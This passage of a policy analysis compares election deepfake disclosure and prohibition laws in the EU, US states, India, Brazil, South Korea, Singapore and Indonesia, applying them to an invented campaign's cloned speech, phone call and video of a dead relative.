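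Article 50(4) can also apply to deployers outside the EU if they foresee that people will use their content there. The Commission's examples include posting a deep fake on the globally accessible internet. An Indian party that publicly posts a cloned speech and expects Tamils in Germany to watch it could therefore have to label it under EU law, though an EU regulator would find it hard to enforce that requirement against a party office in Chennai.

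### American laws by type and trigger

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) counted 31 states with election deepfake laws in June 2026, of which 28 require disclosure and three prohibit certain deepfakes. Public Citizen's list of bills, last updated on 15 June, shows an enacted law in 33 states, but Massachusetts's law expired in February 2025 and a court struck down Hawaii's, leaving 31. The two lists may still differ on individual states, because NCSL included Hawaii in 2025.

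MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, updated in July 2026, also counts 31 states but places Oregon with those that prohibit deepfakes even with a label. Kuckuk's *Deepfakes in Elections* (2025), a presentation for NCSL, lists Oregon as a disclosure state, as does the Montana Legislature's summary, so the right division is probably 28 disclosure states and three prohibition states.

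These trackers sort laws by what they require, not by what triggers the requirement. MultiState's description suggests that realism is the most common test, since most of the laws cover only media realistic enough to convince a reasonable person that the events occurred. Michigan's advertising law and Tennessee's are the clearest examples of laws triggered by the use of AI, while Indiana's and Minnesota's depend on consent.

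Time limits narrow the laws further. Most states that have one regulate only the 90 days before an election, while Texas's period is 30 days and Montana's is 60 for certain elections. In these states, a campaign can release an unlabelled clone four months before the vote and leave it online.

The Kansas Press Association reports that about seven in ten of the AI-assisted political ads in the Wesleyan Media Project's count for early September 2026 carried no AI disclosure. This figure does not show how many campaigns broke the law, because whether an ad needed a disclosure depended on the state, the office sought, the date and the legal trigger for labelling.

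No federal law fills the gaps. The law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) stated on 30 June that federal law did not yet regulate these ads, and policy writing in October and November still treated the matter as one for the states. The Federal Election Commission decided in September 2024 not to write new rules on AI, saying that the existing ban on fraudulently claiming to speak for another candidate applies whatever the technology. That ban does not cover a candidate's clone of herself. In 2024 the FCC proposed requiring on-air disclosure of AI in broadcast political ads, but it had not adopted a binding rule by the time of Wiley's review.

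In Congress, the main dispute has been over whether to stop states from regulating AI at all. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed the moratorium. Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*, issued after Maryland's governor signed the state's law in May 2026, says the Trump administration and some Republicans in Congress were still trying to override state laws.

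### The invented campaign under four laws

The table applies four of these laws to the invented campaign and shows whether each one requires a label, assuming that the law covers the election and the date.

| Law | (a) Speech dubbed into Tamil | (b) Call in her cloned voice | (c) Video of her late father |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, IT Rules | Probably, though the translation exclusion is arguable | Only a service that generates the audio might have to | Yes, if posted on a large platform |
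| EU, Article 50(4) | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Michigan, advertising and phone provisions | Yes, if a paid ad | Yes | Yes, if a paid ad |
| Indiana | No, she consented | No, she consented | Unclear, since he cannot consent |

New York's law would probably require a label on all three items. Item (a) dubs a speech the candidate did give, but it shows her speaking a language she does not speak, which is a significant alteration.

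Indiana's law does not require a label on the phone call, even though, of the three items, the call most resembles something that has already deceived voters. If "without consent" includes people who cannot consent, the law does require a label on the father's video. India's platform rules also handle the call poorly, but the campaign would still have to follow the ECI's instructions.

Even if the father says in the video that he died in 2019 and that his daughter's team wrote his words, Article 50(4) still requires the campaign, as the deployer, to disclose that software generated the video. His statement may keep viewers from being misled, but it doesn't include that disclosure.

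### Drawing the line

*Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Powers Gardner and Cleland, 2026) argues that AI is a poor basis for a legal definition. A narrow definition lets a dishonest campaign tell the same lie with another tool, while a broad one covers photo editing and even autocomplete. New York and India have largely avoided the problem with narrow definitions by referring to software or computers in general. Such wording would have covered the redrawn lips in Manoj Tiwari's 2020 video in Haryanvi, although the voice was a human imitation.

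The same trade-off applies to the kind of change a rule covers. Suppose a campaign posts 100 videos, and software that uses AI has adjusted the colour, reduced the noise or written the subtitles in 80 of them. Four of the 80 also contain a cloned voice or face. If $c$ is the number of labelled videos with a clone and $e$ the number of labelled videos with only ordinary editing, the share of labels that point to a clone is

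$$\frac{c}{c+e} = \frac{4}{4+76} = 5\%.$$

Under a rule covering any use of AI, 19 labels in 20 would mark routine editing, and viewers would soon learn to ignore the label, including on the four clones. Michigan's and Tennessee's laws are narrower than this, because Michigan's word "substantially" and Tennessee's limit to generative AI would exclude much of the routine editing. A rule covering only media intended to harm a candidate would probably label none of the four clones.

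The New York University participants wanted labels on every use of AI, which is evidence for a broad trigger. But they had watched two ads, and people who see hundreds of labelled clips may feel differently. Broad triggers are also easier to enforce, because nobody has to prove what viewers believed, but they are legally riskier in the United States, where courts have blocked some broader election deepfake laws.

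A workable middle position is to require a label when software realistically changes who appears to be speaking, what they appear to say or do, or what appears to have happened, regardless of motive or consent. Colour correction, subtitles and an enhanced sunset would not need a label, while a cloned greeting, a dead leader's endorsement and a generated crowd at a real rally would. The dubbed speech would also need one, because the candidate appears to say Tamil sentences she never spoke. This puts a candidate with an accurate dub at a disadvantage, which careful wording of the label can reduce.

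Some cases would still be unclear. Software that removes a candidate's stammer leaves her words unchanged but misrepresents how she speaks, and voters may reasonably disagree about whether that matters. A regulator can address such cases by publishing examples before the campaign begins, as India's ministry did for routine editing, and adding more when campaigns ask about new cases.

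## Wording and placing the label

A campaign that has to label a clip needs to know what wording to use, how big the label must be and where to put it. The Election Commission of India (ECI) is unusually exact about size, requiring the label to fill a tenth of the screen. It set this size in its third advisory, about 18 months after the first.

### From takedown to labels

The ECI issued its first advisory on 6 May 2024, after two of the seven phases of voting in the general election. Waghre explains that petitioners had gone to the Delhi High Court about deepfakes, and the judges had asked the ECI to consider their concerns. *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (Election Commission of India, 2024) summarizes the resulting instructions, which were about removal. Parties had to stop publishing deepfake audio and video, take down any such material within three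 hours of learning of it, and warn the party member responsible. They also had to report unlawful posts and fake accounts to the platforms.

In the same press note, the ECI tells parties to keep children out of campaigns and avoid depicting harm to animals, so it seems to have seen deepfakes as another kind of bad content. The note does not define "deep fake" or mention labels, so a party that had cloned its own leader with his agreement could not tell whether it had to remove the clip.

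The ECI issued its second advisory on 16 January 2025, shortly before Delhi's state election. Days earlier, Delhi police had opened a case against the Aam Aadmi Party over AI-generated videos of Prime Minister Modi and his home minister, Amit Shah (Joy, 2025). This time the ECI asked parties to label material they had generated or significantly altered with AI as "AI-Generated", "Digitally Enhanced" or "Synthetic Content". It wanted the labels to be "prominent and easily discernible", according to Storyboard18's *Election Commission's advisory to political parties* (2025), but did not specify a size. This was the first usable instruction for a party with an authorized clone, because the ECI was treating synthetic campaign material as acceptable if labelled.

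The ECI issued the third on 24 October 2025, less than two weeks before Bihar began voting. It complained of "hyper-realistic" material that showed political leaders delivering sensitive messages. The labelling clause, which LatestLY (2025) quotes, and the provisions that Joy reports add up to this standard:

- The label must be clear, prominent and legible, with wording "such as" the three phrases from January.
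- On an image or video, it must cover at least 10 percent of the visible display area. In a video it goes at the top of the screen.
- On audio, it must cover the first 10 percent of the duration.
- The name of the entity responsible for generating the content must appear in the metadata or an accompanying caption.
- The party must keep internal records of the material and show them to the ECI on request.

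The January advisory included the word "significantly", but the third advisory, issued in October, does not. It covers any "AI-altered" image, audio or video, so read literally, it requires a label on a portrait sharpened by software as large as the one on an AI recreation of a dead chief minister. The ECI probably did not intend this, but a cautious party cannot be sure.

The ECI issued the October advisory under Article 324 of the constitution, which gives it the superintendence, direction and control of elections. Storyboard18's *ECI cracks down on Deepfakes, mandates labeling of AI generated election campaign* (2025) describes the instructions as binding, and Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI-generated content in political campaigns* (2025) reports that they apply to all general elections and by-elections until further orders. In the late 1970s, the Supreme Court held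 in *Mohinder Singh Gill* that Article 324 lets the ECI act on matters that election law does not cover, but that it must follow any valid legislation. Since election legislation does not deal with AI labels, the ECI has a decent argument that it may require them. But the advisory sets no fine, and its force depends on what the ECI is prepared to do to a party that ignores it.

### The IT ministry drops the number

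The ECI almost certainly borrowed the 10 percent figure from draft changes to the IT Rules, because the two versions are so similar. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) had published the draft two days before the third advisory. MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025) required services that generate synthetic media to put a label on at least "ten percent of the surface area" of a visual, and to make the label audible during the first 10 percent of an audio clip.

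Deccan Herald reported that S. Krishnan, the ministry's top official, defended the draft by saying that labels let audiences make informed choices. That is a good reason to have a label, but it does not explain why the label should cover 10 percent rather than 5 or 20.

According to BABL AI's *India's Tech Industry Urges MeitY to Adopt Flexible Rules*, the software industry group BSA warned that people could easily remove visible labels and recommended machine-readable markers instead, and technology executives said the 10 percent mark might be technically impractical. The nonprofit WITNESS (2025) suggested icons or other clear markings that point viewers to information stored in the file. In December, Krishnan told reporters that he did not think the industry opposed labels and that the ministry was deciding which changes to accept, according to Business Standard.

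The final rules of February 2026 do not specify a percentage. According to Nishith Desai Associates, a visual label must be easy to notice, and an audio recording must begin with a prominent spoken notice. The ministry does not seem to have published its reason for the change. In *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, Singh (2026) reports observers' view that "prominent" allows for technical and creative differences. This is plausible, since the same wording has to cover photographs, six-second clips and podcasts.

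A platform that breaks the IT Rules can lose its "safe harbour", the legal protection from liability for what its users post, but those rules now contain no percentage. The ECI's advisory, a weaker instrument, still contains the 10 percent figure, which it took from a draft that the ministry later abandoned. Deccan Chronicle reports that the ECI applied this standard to Tamil Nadu's 2026 election.

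A party can therefore post a video with a small but noticeable tag that meets the platform's requirement but breaches the ECI's advisory. A tag the platform adds underneath a video doesn't comply with the advisory either, because it covers none of the picture. The sensible course is to follow the ECI's figure, since a label that large will nearly always be prominent.

Vague rules are also harder to enforce, because an official can measure 192 pixels but has to argue about whether a label is prominent. Candidates who want to protect their ratings have a reason to use the smallest label they can defend, since larger type reduced trust more in the American consultants' study.

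Neither "prominent" nor "10 percent" specifies how long the label must stay on screen. In April 2026 the ministry proposed a label that stays visible "throughout the duration of the content", according to ThePrint's *Govt pitches continuous on-screen label for AI-generated content, extends public feedback deadline* (2026). The proposal was part of a larger package of amendments. Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported that in August an official said the ministry might separately issue another part of the package, a rule obliging platforms to follow its advisories. A campaign should check whether the continuous label has become law, though using one anyway has little downside.

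### What 10 percent comes to

A vertical phone video of 1080 by 1920 pixels has 2,073,600 pixels, and a tenth of that is 207,360. A label that runs the full width of the picture must then have a height of

$$\frac{207{,}360}{1080} = 192 \text{ pixels}.$$

If the picture is 7 centimetres wide on the viewer's phone, the strip is about 1.2 centimetres high, which is hard to miss. A horizontal video of 1920 by 1080 pixels has the same number of pixels, but a full-width strip on it is only 108 pixels high. When someone watches it on the same phone held upright, the picture is about 4 centimetres high and the strip about 4 millimetres. Both labels comply, although the first is about three times as tall as the second.

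The rule also measures the area of the label, which could include its background. A party could print tiny letters on a 192-pixel strip, and the label would fail only if an official decided that the letters were not "legible". Video apps could also cover a strip at the top, because they lay their own buttons and captions over the edges of the picture.

For audio, the results are stranger:

| Recording | First 10 percent | Result |
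|---|---|---|
| 10-second voice message | 1 second | Barely time for "AI-generated" |
| 30-second call | 3 seconds | One short sentence |
| 60-second speech | 6 seconds | Room for an explanation |
| 10-minute speech | 1 minute | About 150 words of notice |
| 1-hour rally address | 6 minutes | Longer than most campaign ads |

A notice added in front of a recording also makes the recording longer. If the original lasts $T$ seconds and the notice lasts $n$, the rule requires

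$$n \ge 0.1\,(T+n), \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge \frac{T}{9}.$$

The 10-minute speech then needs nearly 67 seconds of notice. Few people will listen to all of that, and anyone who tunes in after the first minute or so will hear no notice.

The ECI's rule can also be read more leniently. The ministry's draft would have made the label audible *during* the first 10 percent, so in a ten-minute recording a single sentence anywhere in the first minute would have been enough. The ECI's text has the label *covering* that 10 percent, which suggests that it must fill the time. Storyboard18's summary uses "during" even for the ECI's version, and the ECI may well accept a single sentence. But a party that wants to be safe would have to fill the whole minute. The ECI could remove the doubt by changing one word.

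A fixed minimum would work better at both ends. For video, the rule could require letters at least one-thirtieth as tall as the picture is wide, kept on screen throughout. That is 36 pixels on the vertical video and 64 on the horizontal one. An upright phone shows both pictures at the same width, so the letters look the same size on both. Roughly 40 characters of ordinary type fit on a line, and the ECI's 192-pixel strip has room for three lines.

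For audio, the rule could require a notice of at least five seconds before the speaker's first words, repeated every two minutes. A 10-minute speech would carry five notices totaling at least 25 seconds, and a latecomer would never wait more than two minutes for one. Very short messages would need an exception, since five seconds is half of a 10-second greeting.

Florida's 2024 law already uses fixed minimums. A label on a video must stay readable throughout and take up at least 4 percent of the picture's height, which is about 77 pixels on the vertical video. A spoken notice must last at least three seconds and may come at the beginning or the end. Allowing it at the end is a mistake for phone calls, because many people will have hung up by then. The law also covers few clones of a campaign's own candidate, because it applies to ads about candidates only when the maker intends to injure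 one.

The European Union's AI Act does not specify a size for the label. Article 50 requires the label to be clear and distinguishable and to reach people by the time they first see or hear the content, so an announcement at the end would come too late. A campaign that does not follow the Commission's voluntary code of practice must still meet these requirements another way.

### The label's language

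The ECI's clause does not specify a language for the label, and its three sample phrases are all in English. An English label on the invented candidate's Tamil speech would comply with the clause, but some people who need the speech in Tamil would not be able to read the label.

The label should be in the language viewers hear. The campaign is already translating the speech, so translating the label adds almost no cost. The English phrase is worth keeping in smaller letters next to the Tamil, so that officials and people who receive the clip in another state can recognize it.

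Some viewers cannot read a written label. In India's 2011 census, about a quarter of people aged seven and over were not literate. A spoken notice at the start of a video would reach them, along with people who are listening while they do something else. A voice other than the clone's should read the notice. If the clone reads it, people will be puzzled to hear the candidate say that she is not speaking, and listeners who miss the first words will not know where the notice ended.

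### What survives forwarding

The ECI lets a party put the maker's name in the metadata or in a caption, but neither is likely to stay with the clip for long. A WhatsApp caption is separate from the video file, so it is lost when someone saves the video and posts it elsewhere.

Metadata is no more durable. Messaging apps usually compress videos and photographs, which can remove the metadata, and a screenshot never copies it. LeeYouk cites an audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues in which Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube commonly stripped standard provenance signals from uploads. Only 61 percent of the test uploads that carried those signals received a label. The audit did not cover WhatsApp.

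Basis Point Insight's *India's Proposed AI Labelling Rules Won't Stop Deepfakes* uses a hypothetical clip to question at what point a label survives sharing. Someone shares the clip on WhatsApp, screenshots it, reposts it to Instagram, then downloads it and uploads it to YouTube. A caption or metadata would probably be lost at the screenshot. A label printed into the picture would last through every step unless someone cropped it out.

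The ECI's chosen position makes the label easy to crop out. Cutting the 192-pixel strip off the top of a vertical video leaves a normal-looking picture of 1080 by 1728 pixels. A campaign that wants its label to survive cropping can add a second, smaller mark beside the speaker's face, where cropping would ruin the shot.

Nishith Desai Associates note that the IT Rules now extend to services that only transmit synthetic media, so the rules' ban on removing labels and metadata might apply to messaging apps. It is unclear whether an app breaks the rules when its compression discards metadata, especially since the duty to embed metadata applies only where technically feasible.

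WITNESS's *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) points out that the identifier required in the metadata shows which service's tools somebody used but not what the AI did. The rules also do not require a cryptographic signature, so an investigator cannot tell whether someone has altered the data, and each company may use a format that others cannot read.

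WITNESS prefers an open standard such as Content Credentials, a signed record of the edits made to a file, and reports that the EU's code and California's AI Transparency Act are moving toward one. California requires AI providers to use widely adopted industry specifications but does not name any. An open standard would help platforms and investigators, though a contributor to Tech Policy Press who favours such standards concedes that people can still strip or fake the data.

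The ECI's phrase, the entity "responsible for its generation", could mean either the party or its supplier. The party's name belongs in the picture, because a voter learns little from the name of a nine-person studio. The supplier's name can go in the metadata and the party's records.

### Stating what the software did

The ECI's three phrases are only examples, so a party may use more specific wording. The safest way is to start with one of the three and add a few words.

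"Digitally Enhanced" is the label to avoid. It suggests minor changes such as better lighting, much as Michigan's "technical means" label suggested ordinary editing to most viewers in the New York University experiment. A party could put "Digitally Enhanced" on a video of a dead leader endorsing its candidate and comply with the ECI's wording, yet viewers would learn almost nothing accurate about how the video was made.

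The label "AI-Generated" is too broad for content that AI has only partly changed. Before building a system for more detailed labels, LeeYouk interviewed a producer of finance content who did not disclose small AI edits, partly because they worried viewers would assume the whole post was generated and scroll past. Meta similarly changed its "Made with AI" tag to "AI info", which is less objectionable but also less informative, after users complained about the original tag on lightly edited material.

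LeeYouk's system lets creators mark which part of an image AI changed and explain why. The 15 creators who tried it felt that they could explain their decisions more precisely, and the 15 viewers became more aware of partial edits. But viewers who approved of a disclosure did not always trust what the picture showed. LeeYouk also cites a study in which detailed notices on news stories made readers check sources more and trust the stories less, even though they preferred detail. LeeYouk's own test involved only 30 people and images of a war, so it is weak evidence about election videos. A campaign does not need such a detailed label, because it can usually identify the one mistake that a viewer is likely to make and write a short label that addresses it.

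### Labels for the invented campaign

For item (a), the Hindi speech dubbed into Tamil, the label would read, in Tamil:

> AI-generated Tamil voice.
> She gave this speech in Hindi.

The first line keeps viewers from thinking that she speaks Tamil, and the second keeps them from doubting that she made these promises. If the supplier has also redrawn her mouth, the first line should read "AI-generated Tamil voice and lip movements". The strip stays at the top for the full 60 seconds, with the party's name and the English phrase on a third line. The video should also open with a spoken notice in Tamil, in another person's voice. To be safe under the ECI's audio rule, the notice should last about seven seconds, which is $T/9$ for a speech of $T = 60$ seconds.

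The phone call, item (b), has only sound:

> This is an AI-generated voice. The candidate is not on the line.

This label takes about five seconds to say at an ordinary pace, two more than the ECI's minimum for a 30-second call. The extra time leaves room for the second sentence, which matters more than the first. Someone who hears "AI-generated voice" might still think the candidate had arranged to speak to them through a machine, but "not on the line" is hard to misunderstand. A stock voice should read the label before the clone greets the voter by name, because a greeting gets attention and people may not listen to what follows. The caller should then name the party, since a voter on the phone never sees metadata or a caption. Repeating "AI-generated voice" before the call ends would help anyone who picked up late.

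For item (c), the 20-second video of her late father, the strip would read:

> AI-generated. He never said these words.
> His daughter's campaign wrote them.

This label states outright what viewers would have to infer from "AI-generated" alone. Its two lines fit in the 192-pixel strip, with space below for the party's name. They appear from the first frame, and the clone's opening line about his death and the script reaches people who are not looking at the screen. If the campaign instead has the clone recite a passage from one of his real speeches, the label's first line would be false, and the label should give the source: "AI-generated voice. Words from his 2011 speech."

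## Forbidding authorized synthetic media, and what courts have allowed

In Brazil, the invented campaign's three items would be unlawful as campaign advertising even if labeled. The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) prohibits a realistic clone that helps a candidate, even if the depicted person consented and every viewer knows software made it. American judges, by contrast, have blocked much milder laws.

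### Brazil's two categories

The current system dates from February 2024, when the TSE amended its campaign advertising rules before that year's municipal elections. The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024) sorts AI content into material that needs a notice and material that nobody may use.

For the first category, the campaign must state explicitly and prominently that the content is fabricated or manipulated, and name the technology used. An audio clip must open with the notice. A still image must carry it as a watermark and in the audio description for blind voters. A video needs both the opening notice and the watermark, and a leaflet needs the notice on every page that uses AI content. No notice is required for improving picture or sound quality, designing logos, or using customary marketing techniques, such as a montage that puts a candidate and a supporter in one photograph. The last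 exemption is generous, since the montage may show a meeting that never happened.

The second category is the "deep fake". Under the resolution's definition, this is a recording in which software has invented, swapped or changed somebody's likeness or voice, whether that person is alive, dead or fictitious. It covers sound and video. Nobody may use a deep fake to harm or favour a candidacy, "even with authorization".

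The same article begins by prohibiting fabricated content that spreads plainly false facts and could damage the balance of the contest or the integrity of the electoral process. This is the best clue to why consent makes no difference, since the person whose voice a campaign has cloned cannot waive a protection meant for the whole election. A candidate who can pay for a personal greeting to every voter has an advantage over one who can't, even if she agreed to the cloning.

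A separate clause allows campaigns to use avatars and chatbots with a notice, but forbids using them to simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. This rules out the two-way agents that Divyendra Singh Jadoun was demonstrating in India in 2024.

The invented candidate could not use any of her three items. The Tamil dub alters her voice to favour her candidacy, and nothing in the text exempts an accurate translation. The cloned phone call artificially creates her voice, and the father's video falls under the word "dead". She could subtitle the speech instead, but it is less certain that she could use an AI voiceover in a stock voice, because the synthetic narrator might count as a "fictitious person".

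The boundary between the categories is also odd because the ban covers audio and video but not still images. A generated photograph of the late father embracing his daughter may need only a notice, while a two-second clip of the same embrace is illegal. In *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, the election lawyers Coura, Liz and Gomes complain that the rules treat similar situations inconsistently, and point out that generative AI now produces from scratch what a deepfake once needed a real video to make.

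### Penalties and the last four days

If a campaign omits a notice, the platform can remove the content or a court can order its removal. On paper, the penalties for using a deepfake are much heavier. The resolution classes it as abuse of political power and misuse of the media, for which a candidate loses their registration or, after the election, their seat. Criminal charges are also possible, and a judge can add a fine of 5,000 to 30,000 reais to a removal order.

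Losing the seat is one of the few penalties large enough to deter a campaign that expects to get away with nine out of ten unlabelled clones. But judges may be less willing to impose a harsher penalty on someone voters have just elected. In Correio Braziliense's *TSE contra a desinformação* (2026), the lawyer Luís Antônio da Silva Filho described a scale from content removal and fines up to loss of the mandate "in the most serious cases". The resolution's text contains no such scale for deepfakes.

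Regional electoral courts used the 2024 rules to remove AI-manipulated content from social networks and messaging apps during the municipal elections. The TSE (2026) upheld the ban against a candidate who had altered the images and voices of international public figures so that they seemed to support him. That was an easy case because the endorsements were false and the public figures were impersonated.

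The court then added a blackout, which the judges approved unanimously on 2 March 2026 (Richter, 2026, *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*). From 72 hours before voting ends until 24 hours after, TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) prohibits publishing, republishing or paying to promote new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure, "even if labelled". Polling stations close at 5 p.m. Brasília time, so the blackout for the first round on Sunday 4 October 2026 ran from Thursday afternoon to Monday afternoon.

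The 2024 ban already covered cloned voices and realistic video, so the blackout mostly adds a ban on material that was legal with a notice, such as AI photographs of the candidate. Its purpose is presumably to stop a campaign from releasing material too late for anyone to rebut. In Marquart's experiment, a false accusation against a real video still worked three days later, which makes 72 hours look like a sensible minimum.

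The ban has two large gaps. The word "new" seems to let a campaign post an AI image on Wednesday and leave it online through Sunday. Also, none of the resolution's advertising rules apply to messages that individuals send consensually, in private or in restricted groups. That exemption does not cover a party that mass-mails a clone, but it probably covers a supporter who forwards the clone to a family WhatsApp group on the eve of the vote.

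India has a shorter silence period. In the 48 hours before voting ends, campaigns may not display election matter on television or by similar means, and this ban applies equally to a labelled AI clone and an ordinary speech.

### The Bolsonaro video

In September 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court sentenced former president Jair Bolsonaro to 27 years in prison for leading a coup attempt. He was under house arrest on humanitarian grounds when his Liberal Party nominated his son Flávio, a senator, for president at its national convention on 25 July 2026. The party showed the convention an AI video of Jair Bolsonaro endorsing his son.

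The simulated Bolsonaro began by telling the audience that they were not seeing him but "a simulation of my image and my voice" made with AI, Correio Braziliense reports. It then complained of being "imprisoned and silenced by an arbitrary decision" and asked supporters to receive Flávio "with open arms", according to TVT News' *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026).

This notice was better than most on campaign clones because it came first, used plain words and covered both face and voice. But it left out who wrote the script and whether Bolsonaro had approved it. Voters would most want those facts when a court has confined the speaker to his house, and the same facts mattered most when Imran Khan's party played his cloned voice in Pakistan.

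Correio Braziliense's *Uso de IA na disputa divide STF e TSE* (2026) describes opposing views of the video from Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court and Kassio Nunes Marques, the TSE's president. A federation of three left-wing parties, led by President Lula's Workers' Party, asked the TSE to take the video down. It argued that the Liberal Party had used a prohibited deepfake and had started campaigning too early, since the law allowed campaign advertising only from 16 August. Flávio's lawyers replied that a message at a party convention is not campaign advertising.

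On 1 September the TSE sided with Flávio by four votes to three. Nunes Marques, who wrote the leading opinion, reasoned that the convention was an event for party members, that the video contained no explicit request for votes, and that streaming it online did not automatically turn it into advertising aimed at the electorate. André Mendonça, Dias Toffoli and Antonio Carlos Ferreira agreed with him. Jair Bolsonaro had appointed Nunes Marques and Mendonça to the Supreme Court, but Lula had appointed Toffoli, so the vote did not neatly follow party lines.

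The court also adopted a general test. Putting together the accounts in TVT News and Meio News' *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026), the ban now applies only when content meets three criteria:

1. It is realistic enough to pass for a genuine recording.
2. It creates, reproduces or alters the image, voice or expression of a person, living, dead or fictitious.
3. It is electoral advertising.

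Both outlets report that the third criterion passed by five votes to two. AP's *Brazil’s electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (2026) instead reports that the 5–2 vote was on the definition of a deepfake. The Brazilian account is probably right, since it is more specific and names Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva and Floriano de Azevedo Marques as the two dissenters on the third criterion. Estela Aranha voted against Flávio but with the majority on that criterion, which suggests that she accepted the limit but still thought the video was advertising.

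The dissenters' reading of the text seems stronger. The 2024 resolution has an article that applies the deepfake rules to political content published outside the campaign period. Under the same resolution, an explicit request for votes need not use the words "vote for" and can be inferred from expressions with the same meaning. Asking people to welcome a man with open arms as a presidential candidate comes close to such a request. The majority's worry about treating party meetings as advertising is reasonable, but the ban already addressed it by covering only content meant to harm or favour a candidacy.

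Flávio's campaign could not have relied on this ruling to run the same video as an advertisement in September, even with the notice. The video realistically reproduces a real person, and by then it would have been advertising. The ruling does allow a single showing at a convention, streamed publicly, before the campaign officially starts. A party could therefore show all its clones at its convention for the next election.

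### The pending cases and the October vote

On the day of the judgment, Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes* (2026) reported that the ruling could affect more than 50 electoral cases involving several kinds of digital manipulation, including videos simulating political support and opinion polls that did not exist.

Judges in those cases can now apply the new test, and the results differ. A realistic video in which a governor seems to back a candidate is still prohibited if a campaign published it as advertising after 16 August. A chart of an invented poll depicts nobody, so it fails the second criterion, and a judge would have to rely instead on the rule against fabricated content that spreads false facts. A cartoon fails the first criterion. Anything from before 16 August raises the same dispute as the convention video. Because each criterion narrows the ban's literal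 scope, the judgment probably helped more defendants than it hurt.

Enforcement before the October election mostly consisted of removals. By 14 September the TSE had taken down more than 40 items in the legal fight between the Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro campaigns, according to Sputnik Brasil's *Mídia* (2026). The total includes misuse of AI, disinformation, unproven accusations of crime and ordinary breaches of advertising rules, so it gives little indication of how many clones there were and doesn't show how many had their subject's consent.

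The Liberal Party also brought a complaint, which reached the full court in August. It objected to an Instagram video by Lindbergh Farias, a Workers' Party deputy, calling it premature negative advertising against Flávio (TSE, 2026). Lawyers for each side in Brazil watch the other's posts, which helps catch attacks, but nobody has the same incentive to report a flattering clone that only the candidate's own supporters receive.

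The ban should work best on radio and television, where rivals can record the ads. AP reports that broadcasters had to set aside 14 minutes a day for nearly 1,000 thirty-second ads before the first round. The ban provides no special way to find a call made with a cloned voice or a personalized WhatsApp video.

### South Korea, Singapore and Indonesia

Since January 2024, South Korea's election law has forbidden anyone, in the 90 days before a vote, to make, edit, distribute, show or post AI-made sound, images or video for campaigning if the material is hard to distinguish from reality. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won. Before the 90-day period, the same material needs a label. The ban has no exception for consent, so it applies even to a candidate's own use. "AI Yoon", the avatar that Yoon Suk-yeol's party put online on 1 January 2022, 67 days before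 the election, would now be illegal.

The Korean law applies even to content that depicts no particular person, such as a realistic generated crowd or a flood that never happened. It therefore covers more subject matter than Brazil's ban, but for a shorter time.

Singapore's parliament passed its law in October 2024, and the law first applied in the May 2025 general election. From the day the government calls an election until polls close, nobody may publish digitally generated or manipulated online election advertising that realistically shows a candidate saying or doing something she did not. The ban covers flattering content as well as hostile content. A candidate's approval of a clone does not exempt it, because the test is whether she actually said or did what it shows. The law applies only to depictions of candidates, so it does not cover dead leaders.

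Indonesia's rule comes from a January 2025 Constitutional Court decision interpreting the phrase "self-image" in the election law, which concerns how candidates present themselves to voters. The court held that a candidate's photograph must be genuine and recent, without excessive manipulation using AI. In 2019, the same court dismissed a complaint from a losing candidate for the regional representatives' chamber, who said his rival, Evi Apita Maya, had edited her ballot photograph to look more attractive.

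Of these rules, Indonesia's most clearly covers a candidate's own use, because candidates supply their own campaign photographs. It is also the narrowest and vaguest. It does not cover voice clones, and the word "excessive" gives photographers little guidance. For example, Prabowo Subianto's chubby-cheeked cartoon might count as a heavily manipulated photograph, or it might not count as a photograph at all.

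The table applies the bans to the invented campaign during the restricted period, leaving aside separate labelling duties.

| Ban | (a) Speech dubbed into Tamil | (b) Call in her cloned voice | (c) Video of her late father |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| South Korea, last 90 days | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Singapore, during the election | Arguable, since she gave the speech but not in Tamil | Probably allowed, since it isn't online | Allowed |
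| Indonesia, candidate photographs | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Singapore's ban has the strangest coverage in the table. It may cover the dub, the least deceptive item, but it does not cover the dead father and probably does not cover the call.

### What American judges blocked

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects political speech especially strongly, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court refused to withdraw protection from statements merely because they are false. A law that singles out speech by its content normally has to pass "strict scrutiny", which requires the government to prove that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve it. Judges therefore ask why existing fraud and defamation laws are not enough.

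In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire, made a mock campaign ad in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her the ultimate diversity hire. California passed two election deepfake laws that September, and Kohls immediately sued to challenge them.

The first law, AB 2839, prohibited maliciously spreading materially deceptive election content, such as a fake likely to harm a candidate's reputation, in the 120 days before an election. Candidates could show themselves saying something they had not said only if the content stated that it "has been manipulated", and satire needed a similar notice. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of the law. He held that it restricted far more than speech causing provable harm, such as defamation, and that requiring a notice on satire compelled speech.

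The size of the notice was part of the problem. On a video, its letters could be no smaller than the *largest* other text on the screen. Mendez found that on Kohls's video the notice would fill the whole screen and drown out the joke. A candidate's own clone would have met the same difficulty. Suppose that her slogan appears in letters 120 pixels high on a vertical video of 1080 by 1920 pixels, that letters are about three-quarters as wide as they are high, and that lines are 180 pixels apart. Each line then holds 12 characters, and "This video has been manipulated" takes three lines:

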